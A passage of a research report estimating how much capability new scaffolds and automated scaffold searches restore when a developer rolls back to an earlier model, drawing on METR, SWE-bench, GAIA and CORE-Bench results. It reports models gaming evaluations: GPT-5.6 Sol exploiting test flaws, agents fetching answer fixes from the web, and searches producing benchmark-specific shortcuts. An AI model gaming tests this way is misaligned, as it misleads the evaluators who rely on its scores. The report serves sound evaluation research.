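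He measured the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The comparison covered two models and four scaffolds. ReAct, in the version METR now uses, is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions and several more rate them, and the agent takes only the highest-rated action. Codex is a loop much like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is a loop that can also start subordinate agents to search code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds have much longer prompts, with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

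METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Jurkovic added Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, then compared each pair by bootstrapping, which repeats the comparison on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the second leans towards METR's own scaffold.

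Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, according to a preliminary result from Jurkovic. Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 was still gaining somewhat as it neared its limit, so Jurkovic repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens to check whether the commercial scaffolds might have needed more.

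He also read transcripts of runs in which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than METR's. Some failures came from scoring code that rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and he rescored those. Others arose because companies design Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once identified its solution as weak at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling agents not to give up early, could improve the commercial scaffolds moderately. He also thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better in that scaffold, though probably not by more than a factor of two in time horizon. Earlier METR tests of Claude Code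 and Codex with other models had shown no major gains.

Each model ran in scaffolds of about its own age, so none of these results tests a rollback. They do suggest that a recent checkpoint would gain little from switching from a simple loop to an elaborate commercial product, at least when it works alone on tasks like METR's. For much older checkpoints, the switch itself may be difficult. When METR (2026) introduced its current task suite and evaluation software in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have required significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold.

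### How much remains to be elicited

Some AI researchers argue from results like METR's that once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, better elicitation can add little capability. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to long tasks with tools, so training has probably built useful habits into the weights, as it did with step-by-step reasoning. Models may have more unused ability on tasks whose success is hard to check. But these researchers think they can put an upper limit on this too, by assuming that better elicitation would raise the model's performance on such tasks to its level on tasks it has practised. They make an exception for very large inference budgets. If they are right, rolling back from one well-trained model to an earlier one removes most of the capability the later model had gained, because new scaffolds would restore little of it.

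The evidence for this view comes largely from tasks similar to those developers train on. *How to game the METR plot* examines the published descriptions of METR's tasks that take people about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and finds that most are hacking exercises or machine-learning engineering, which developers can easily target in training. Scaffolds have the least to add on such tasks and make a much larger difference on some other benchmarks.

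METR's time-horizon measure is also becoming less useful for this purpose. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its ReAct scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as successes pushed the result beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Uncertainty that large would hide a modest scaffold effect.

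People who think much capability remains to be elicited point to optimisation tasks, in which an agent keeps improving a solution and has to decide for itself when to stop. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt to get a smaller model to produce poems that a hidden AI judge would score highly. The agent could ask the judge to score a limited number of poems. As this limit rose, the agent requested more scores but used a smaller fraction of the limit.

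Two changes outside the weights roughly doubled the model's results at every budget. One was a prompt that gave general advice on searching and assured the model that the judge's taste was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible. The other was a handoff in which the scaffold shut down the agent whenever it submitted an answer and started a fresh copy with all the files and a summary of the work so far. The assurance alone raised the score of another model, GPT-5.5, from 0.133 to 0.412 at one budget.

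Pushing the agent to use its whole budget worked much less well. When the scaffold rejected final answers until the agent had used 95% of the budget, the agent wasted scores by resubmitting old prompts in large batches. When the scaffold only told it to work harder, the agent usually said it had run out of ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. A more complex scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents, did not help.

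These gains would remain after a rollback, and they require little more than some text and extra tokens. But they come from a single kind of task with five hidden judges. The assurance also told the agent something true about the task that a real user might not know. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a well-defended program can't promise the agent that one exists.

The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. A larger token budget doesn't help an agent that stops early, which may partly explain why quadrupling the budget barely helped Claude Code. The poem experiments changed the agent's decision to stop, and Jurkovic also expected some benefit from telling agents not to give up. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR had already classed giving up with plenty of budget left as a "spurious" failure, meaning one that a little training or scaffold work can fix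 and that is weak evidence about underlying capability. METR advised evaluators to fix such failures or count the runs as successes. It considered abandoning a particular approach too soon a harder case, because the obvious correction can make an agent persist with hopeless approaches. METR presented these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested.

A stronger model may be able to elicit abilities that a weaker model fails to elicit from itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself in Codex raised its accuracy by 0.17, while scaffolds written by stronger models raised it by 0.31. After a rollback, the earlier model could therefore use a scaffold that the later model wrote before being withdrawn.

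## One model under different scaffolds

The closest public record of an earlier model running in newer scaffolds is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and updated in October. Several groups ran it in different scaffolds on the same programming benchmark, and in early 2025 Anthropic published scores for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together, these results include the scores needed to calculate a recovered share, although nobody collected them to study rollbacks.

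### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code as it stood just before the original programmers fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests from the original fix, which are hidden from the agent.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, built a deliberately simple scaffold for this benchmark. The scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with it. The best public system known to use the same model, a programming assistant called Aide (AI Agent Index, *Aide*), solved 62.2%. Aide spent extra inference compute on each problem.

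The 33% is a low starting point, however. Anthropic also used a simple scaffold, with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and its October release solved 49.0%, according to *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The same announcement gives 33.4% for the June release, but that result and the earlier 33% come from different weights in different scaffolds. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified* lists another result for the October release, 38.0%, at a total cost of $67.

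| Scaffold | June 2024 release | October 2024 release |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues | 26.9% | 33.1% |
| Princeton's run | – | 38.0% |
| Plain scaffold of Anthropic | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Aide | – | 62.2% (probably this release) |

The two simple scaffolds offered similar tools, yet the October release scored 16 points higher in Anthropic's. The stopping rule probably explains part of this. Anthropic let the model continue until it considered the task finished or had filled its 200,000-token input. It reports that many successful runs took hundreds of turns, so a limit of 50 messages would have ended them early. Anthropic had also refined its tools, for example by making the editing tool require full file paths because models made mistakes with relative paths after changing directory.

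The June release gained only 6.5 points from the same change of scaffold. Anthropic had optimised its scaffold for the October release, which could make better use of the extra turns in a longer run because it corrected itself more often and tried different solutions where older models repeated a mistake.

### Two rollbacks calculated

Suppose Anthropic had rolled back from the October release to the June release. The table contains both models in both simple scaffolds. If the scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues stands for the original one and Anthropic's for the current one, then:

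Recovered share = (33.4 − 26.9) / (49.0 − 26.9) = 6.5 / 22.1 ≈ 29%

The labels reverse the order in which the two groups published, but the calculation only requires one scaffold to be stronger than the other. With 500 problems, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way on each score, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The June release in the stronger scaffold also matched the October release in the weaker one. A developer that had tested the October release only in the weaker scaffold, then rolled back to the June release and switched to the stronger scaffold, would have measured no loss of capability.

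A rollback from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the October release of 3.5 comes out differently. According to Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, Anthropic reached 70.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a heavier scaffold that combined several attempts. Taking Anthropic's 49.0% as the original score and Aide's 62.2% as the score with current techniques gives:

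Recovered share = (62.2 − 49.0) / (70.3 − 49.0) = 13.2 / 21.3 ≈ 62%

Pimpale and colleagues do not specify which release Aide used. Aide's result dates from the last weeks of 2024, so the October release is much more likely. If Aide used the June release, the original score falls to 33.4% and the share rises to 78%. The calculation also treats Aide and Anthropic's heavier scaffold as equivalent, although they were different programs.

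With a plain scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7%, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic's run covered only 489 of the 500 problems. If the other 11 count as failures, the score is 62.3%, almost exactly what Aide, a public system, had already achieved with the earlier model. Withdrawing Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of its plain-scaffold score would therefore not have reduced the capability already available, as measured by this benchmark.

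*OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) reports the public leaderboard standings on 28 December 2024, about two months after the October release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by outside developers and using that release, ranked third, while Anthropic's own entry with the same weights ranked ninth.

Pimpale and colleagues also used release dates and users' ratings of models in head-to-head comparisons to predict when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted that agents with the best public scaffolds would do so around March 2026, and agents in their simple scaffold only in January 2028. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the predicted difference was only six months, which they attributed to the much smaller effort people had put into scaffolds for it. If they are right, a small published gain from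 scaffolding on a dangerous task may only mean that few people have worked on scaffolds for it.

The forecast date of January 2028 was too late. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, by early October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 93% of a large sample of the easier problems and 37 of the 45 hardest, using a scaffold with a single command-line tool. Weighted by the size of the two groups, its overall score was about 92%. Developers had evidently improved the models' performance in simple scaffolds much faster than the trend implied.

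### Tuning, leaked fixes and faulty tests

The benchmark behind these shares has several known faults. Developers can tune a scaffold to its public problems by hand, and Pimpale and colleagues observe that the strongest entries often include separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Automatic search for better scaffolds, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, can overfit a benchmark in the same way. Aide's score is the highest among many entries, so it probably includes some luck. Tuning and luck both make the recovered share larger than it would be on unfamiliar work.

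Leaked fixes can distort the share in the other direction. The fixes are public, and Epoch AI rates the risk that models were trained on them as high. A later model usually has more recent training data, which may include more of the fixes, and this would widen the gap the earlier model has to close.

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. When *What Does a Harness Buy?* first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the models fetched the original fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of those attempts, and 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. The study discarded the affected results and cut off web access. Adding a browser to an old agent could therefore greatly raise its score on this benchmark without making it better at programming.

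Some of the tests are also wrong. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, and Anthropic found that some agents solved the reported problem but failed the hidden tests. Such errors matter most when the later model is near the maximum score.

### Small differences between coding scaffolds

Systems on the public leaderboard range from simple loops to ones that generate many solutions and review them, according to SWE-bench. Controlled comparisons from 2026 that change only the scaffold show much smaller differences on coding tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range of 33% to 62%.

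In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. The instructions were largely the same in all three scaffolds, but each kept its own tools, method of preparing the model's input and rules for retrying.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
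|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The scaffolds' scores differed by at most 8 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 50 tasks. But they failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

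The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably overstated. Goose's total with Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn, but an agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, and the instructions and tool descriptions of even a very light scaffold take up about 800 tokens. Goose may therefore have left repeated text out of its count. Vats and Golev also list differences in accounting among the likely causes of the difference.

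*What Does a Harness Buy?* runs seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. It also repeats runs with nothing changed, to compare the effect of a new scaffold with ordinary variation. On the 45 hardest usable problems of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of problems, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. On the remaining problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

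The costs differed more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, though Claude Code did not solve detectably more problems. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Some older models can't accept that much text, so an early checkpoint might not run in such a scaffold without changes.

The study also tested DeepSeek's V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash, and returning from the newer model to the older one could stand in for a rollback. In OpenCode, V4-Flash solved 19 of the 45 hardest problems, and V4.1-Flash solved 27 in each of two runs. In mini-SWE-agent, V4-Flash solved 22, and V4.1-Flash solved 21 in one run and 20 in the other. A rollback would therefore appear to remove a good part of the model's ability in OpenCode but none in mini-SWE-agent. The sample is too small to settle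 the size of the effect, but a developer that tests with a single scaffold could draw either conclusion.

Updating a scaffold that already works seems to add little. On the hardest problems, Claude Opus 5's results differed by at most one problem between a newer version of Claude Code and one from a year earlier. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that ran the same model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

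### Larger differences on GAIA and CORE-Bench

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general assistants, which may have to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the easier and intermediate questions, with three attempts at each. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. The baseline was the plain ReAct loop. In the second scaffold, one role divides the task into parts, another carries them out and a third reviews the results. In the third scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, and a fresh copy of the model carries it out.

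On the intermediate questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. This figure excludes runs that crashed because of a defect in the software connecting the scaffolds to the model. The defect mostly affected Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, where Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts on these questions. If crashed runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Excluding the crashed runs is fairer to the planning scaffolds, but it may overstate their advantage if longer attempts at harder questions crashed more often.

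The scaffolds also had different tools. Starace had intended to give all three the same ones, but ReAct kept its standard web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's gap is between ReAct and both planning scaffolds, so better access to search may explain it just as well as planning does. The result is therefore weak evidence that rearranging the steps of an agent's work can add 28 points by itself.

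Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and between 4 and 13 points for the three flagship models. On the intermediate questions, with crashed runs counted as wrong, it was 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 for Opus, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. With crashed runs excluded, Opus and Sonnet had the largest gaps, at 28 and 22 points. All the models ran with their reasoning modes turned off, which may have made a planning scaffold more helpful. These data give no firm reason to expect an earlier model to gain more or less from scaffolding than its successor.

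The largest difference was on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Correcting the grading, without changing the scaffold, then raised the score to 95%.

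The post gives enough results, all apparently from before the corrections, to calculate two more rollbacks:

| Rollback | Earlier model, CORE-Agent | Earlier model, Claude Code | Later model, Claude Code | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 62% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | 78% | about −33% |

Switching to Claude Code would regain almost half the gap for Sonnet 4, but Opus 4.1 would do worse there than in the older scaffold, CORE-Agent. Developers could keep Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so its score would stay at 51%. CORE-Bench has only a few dozen tasks, so the drop of about 9 points for Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the gain of 36 points for Opus 4.5 is too large for that. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so a developer using only that scaffold would have thought the newer model was weaker.

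### What makes a scaffold effect large

METR found no difference in Opus 4.5's performance between Claude Code and METR's own simple loop. Much of the 36-point gain therefore probably came from CORE-Agent being a poor fit for Opus 4.5, rather than from a general advantage of Claude Code. The leaderboard team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

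Many large effects similarly come from a bad baseline. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In its own tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. Of the 34 attempts OpenCode ended on a truncated answer, 33 failed. A rolled-back model regains whatever performance it lost to such faults at release, provided that its newer scaffold has no faults of its own. If the newer scaffold ended attempts on truncated answers, the rollback would look more effective than it is.

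Tools make a large difference when the task requires them. A question about recent events may be impossible to answer without search. But a model with a command line can already read files, edit them and run tests, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that Claude Opus 5 solved about as many of the hardest problems after Claude Code's file-editing tools were removed. Software that manages a model's input can matter more when the input limit is small. The paper cites an experiment by Lewis in which such software nearly doubled a small model's score with a limit of 20,000 tokens. Older checkpoints with small input limits might gain similarly, but the experiment did not test them.

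Training can make a model depend on a particular scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that fine-tuning varied far less. The leaderboard team suspected something similar in Opus 4.5, which Anthropic may have tuned to work well with Claude Code. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before such tuning would remove the benefit, even if Claude Code stayed in place.

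The evidence that developers have tuned their released models to their own scaffolds is mixed. On the easier SWE-bench problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the two other scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's own scaffold, tested with V4-Flash on the hardest problems, scored within the range of the other three. Tuning also doesn't explain the older models' CORE-Bench results well, since Sonnet 4 gained 14 points from Claude Code and Opus 4.1 lost about 9. A developer measuring a rollback would therefore have to run the earlier checkpoint in both its old scaffold and the current one, and use the higher score.

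## Scaffolds that AI systems improve while the weights stay fixed

Engineers still write most scaffolds by hand. In 2026, several research groups used AI systems to do this work instead. These systems read an agent's failures and rewrite its scaffold while the weights stay fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes "typically faster and more easily reversible" than changes to the weights. After a rollback, anyone with access to the old checkpoint could use these methods to fit a new scaffold to it, often within hours.

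### The search loop

The forerunner is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe it, rewrites its own scaffold with frozen weights. Most later methods follow the same loop:

1. Run the agent on a set of practice tasks and record its messages, its tool calls and the grader's verdicts.
2. Look through the records of failed runs for mistakes that recur.
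3. Have a model propose edits to the scaffold that would prevent those mistakes.
4. Test each edited scaffold, ideally also on held-out tasks whose records the proposing model has not seen.
5. Keep the edits that help, and repeat the loop with the new scaffold.

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model proposes the edits to its scaffold. The system groups failures by what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Two runs that ran out of time may therefore fall into different groups and lead to different edits. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system keeps an edit only if the agent solves more tasks in either the practice set or the held-out set, and no fewer in the other.

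*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, to improve the scaffold. This model is often stronger than the one the scaffold runs. It can search the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold tried so far, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

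The run records mattered most. On a text-classification problem, the median scaffold reached 50.0% accuracy when Opus could read the full records, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and written summaries. A developer's logs of an old model's failures are therefore useful for improving that model later.

### What Self-Harness gained

Self-Harness starts from a bare scaffold with a short prompt and tools for handling files and running commands. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three models on Terminal-Bench-2.0 (64 command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified (100 programming problems) and AppWorld (180 tasks that span several applications).

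| Benchmark | Model | All tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 46.0% → 52.5% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5% → 41.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 52.0% → 55.5% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
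| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 48.6% → 58.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.5% → 52.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 44.4% → 85.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks, with the budget and evaluation unchanged. The edits were often only a few lines long. MiniMax's final scaffold for Terminal-Bench differs from the first in three instructions. Two are to create the required output file early and to use the right format for images. The third, given after 50 tool messages, is to stop repeating a failed approach.

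The gains depend partly on how much the first scaffold lacked. GLM-5 gained 40.6 points on AppWorld, where the edits that were kept dealt with fetching complete data from the applications and finishing tasks correctly. A competent engineer might have included such instructions from the start. On the held-out SWE-bench problems, GLM-5 gained only 1.5 points, or one more success in 66 attempts.

The held-out scores are also somewhat too high, because the system used them to decide which edits to keep, and the top scorer among many candidates tends to be one that was lucky. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* gives an upper limit on the average overestimate of s√(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates and s is the typical random error in each measured score. In that study, s was 0.023 for a single run, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 to 30 candidates, the overestimate could therefore reach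 0.05 to 0.06, which is as large as some of the gains that such searches report. Averaging four runs per candidate halves this limit.

### A worked rollback from Gemini to Qwen

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) reports scores for two models, each run with two scaffolds. One was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and the other was Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The study used seven business tasks, such as auditing a payroll and managing a website. For each task, Gemini read Qwen's failures and proposed changes to Qwen's scaffold, with a search budget of $20. Yu and colleagues then tested both models with the original and revised scaffolds on items that the search had not used.

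If Qwen stands for the earlier model and Gemini for the later one, then:

Recovered share = (78.0 − 29.2) / (93.6 − 29.2) = 48.8 / 64.4 ≈ 76%

A developer that had tested Gemini only with the base scaffold would have recorded a score of 84.4%. Against that score, Qwen closes 48.8 percentage points of a 55.2-point gap, or 88%.

| Task | Qwen, base scaffold | Qwen, evolved scaffold | Gemini, base scaffold | Gemini, evolved scaffold | Recovered share |
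|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll auditing | 13.9% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 82% |
| Budget approval | 67.5% | 87.6% | 97.2% | 93.2% | 78% |
| Stock alerts | 16.7% | 76.7% | 51.7% | 94.4% | 77% |
| Anomaly detection | 0.6% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89% |
| Browser automation | 38.4% | 97.3% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 96% |
| Website management | 0.0% | 43.3% | 71.1% | 85.6% | 51% |
| Code refactoring | 67.2% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 16% |
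| Average | 29.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 76% |

On stock alerts and browser automation, Qwen with the evolved scaffold outscored Gemini with the base one. A scaffold can restore little capability when the model isn't missing instructions that the scaffold could supply, as in code refactoring, where the only lasting edit was a new search tool.

Qwen and Gemini come from different companies and differ greatly in size, so neither is an earlier version of the other. The search also fitted a scaffold to each task separately, and the test items were new examples of the same seven tasks. Many of the edits state facts that Qwen lacked, such as the overtime policy in the payroll audit or the right way to read figures from a website's administration page, and would be of little use on other tasks.

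Some of the baseline scores are low because of gaps in the base scaffold. In website management, the scaffold had no tool for submitting a finished answer in the required form, and in anomaly detection, Qwen needed an explicit instruction to call the upload tool. The result does not depend on these two tasks, since the recovered share for the other five is 79%.

### Other pairs of models

Several other studies provide enough scores for the same calculation. The results vary widely:

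| Weaker and stronger model | Tasks | Model that proposed the edits | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Seven business tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Website management | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-5 | SWE-bench Verified, held-out | Each model for itself | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench-2.0, held-out | Each model for itself | 43% |
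| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-5 | AppWorld, held-out | Each model for itself | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | Travel planning, held-out | Kimi K3 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |

The two Gemini rows suggest that the gain from an evolved scaffold depends heavily on the starting point. Yu and colleagues also tested Gemma, a small Google model, on website management. With the base scaffold, Gemma solved 46.7% of the items, while Qwen solved none. Gemma's own evolved scaffold raised its score only to 55.6%.

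The Qwen3.5 models come from one family but differ in size, not age. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, a separate scaffold search for each model raised the smaller one's held-out score from 0.164 to 0.297 and the larger one's from 0.323 to 0.442. The smaller model's improved score nearly matched the larger one's original score, but its gain was only 48% of what it needed to match the larger one's improved score.

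In the Claude figure, the original score is Haiku's 27.5% in Claude Code. With scaffolds from Meta-Harness, Haiku reached 37.6% and Opus reached 76.4%. Even in Claude Code, the weakest of its listed scaffolds, Opus scored 20 points above Haiku's best result. Going from Opus back to Haiku would therefore have removed most of the capability on these long, difficult tasks. Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds and scored them on the same 89 tasks, which probably inflates both models' scores.

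### Shortcuts and extra compute

A higher score after a scaffold search may not mean that the agent has become more capable. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide each gain into three parts:

- **Extra inference compute:** the gain from running the original scaffold with as much compute as the new one uses, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote.
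- **Overfitting:** the drop in score when the shortcuts in the new scaffold are disabled. An AI agent looks for shortcuts that work only because of how the benchmark was made, and a person checks its findings.
- **The remainder:** an upper limit on improvement that might carry over to other tasks, since the audit may have missed some shortcuts.

A small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. About 6 of these points came from extra compute, 6 from overfitting, and at most 15 from general improvement.

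Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra compute explained 14%. These figures varied greatly between benchmarks. Overfitting was dominant in mathematics and a household game but much less common in programming.

The mathematics benchmark had a flaw that all three search methods found independently. Many questions included an answer option of the form "another option is correct, but a stronger result can be proved." This option was right every time it appeared in the practice questions, so the smallest model's new scaffold picked it automatically. On the test, the agent correctly answered all 53 questions with this option but only 22 of the other 71. Testing on held-out questions could not reveal the shortcut because they had the same flaw.

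In the household game, a search led by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 0% to 100% on the practice tasks. The final scaffold was a 503-line program that never called the model. It included a table of 47 objects and the likely locations of each. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus already knew the game well and wrote that knowledge into the program.

A rollback would not lower that score, since the program would work the same with any checkpoint, however weak. The program is useless outside the game, so Ding and colleagues reasonably count it as overfitting. But a program that carries out one dangerous task can do harm even if it is useless for anything else. Similarly, the payroll rules in Qwen's scaffold let it audit that payroll without giving it any general skill in accounting.

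Ding and colleagues count gains from extra compute separately, because they don't come from a better scaffold design. After a rollback, though, the earlier model can still use the larger compute budget, so these gains are real recovery, but at a higher running cost. Ding and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that scaffold search does not reliably beat sampling or revising more answers with the same total compute.

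Gains often shrink on new tasks. Excluding the household game, gains were smaller on held-out tasks than on practice tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and in four cases the new scaffold did worse than the original. Two of those four were programming cases in which the audit had found no shortcuts, so the gain left after discounting shortcuts can still overstate how much will carry over to new tasks. Choosing scaffolds by their scores on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in the other six.

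### Moving scaffolds and skill files between models

Most of these studies fit the scaffold to the weaker model, which improves its results. On the day of a rollback, however, the available scaffold is usually one fitted to the later model. The studies therefore show what an earlier model could gain after a new scaffold search, but they are weaker evidence of its score on the first day.

The closest test of moving a finished scaffold between models comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues searched for a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems in a library of more than 500,000 and adds them to the model's input. They chose the final version using GPT-OSS-20B, then gave it unchanged to four other models, all of which had scored lower than GPT-OSS-20B without the library. All five models improved on 200 olympiad-level problems, by 1.6 to 8.7 points and by 4.7 on average. GPT-OSS-20B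 gained 3.0.

Much of this gain came from having the library at all, since searching it with a standard keyword search added 3.4 points on average. A rolled-back model would keep such a library unless the developer removed it.

Scaffolds fitted to Qwen's mistakes also raised Gemini's score by 9.2 points, which lowers the recovered share from 88% to 76%. Gemini followed the step-by-step calculation rules in 94.2% of its runs, while Qwen did so in only 30.8%, even though the search had produced the rules for Qwen. A weaker model may therefore not use the knowledge that a scaffold contains.

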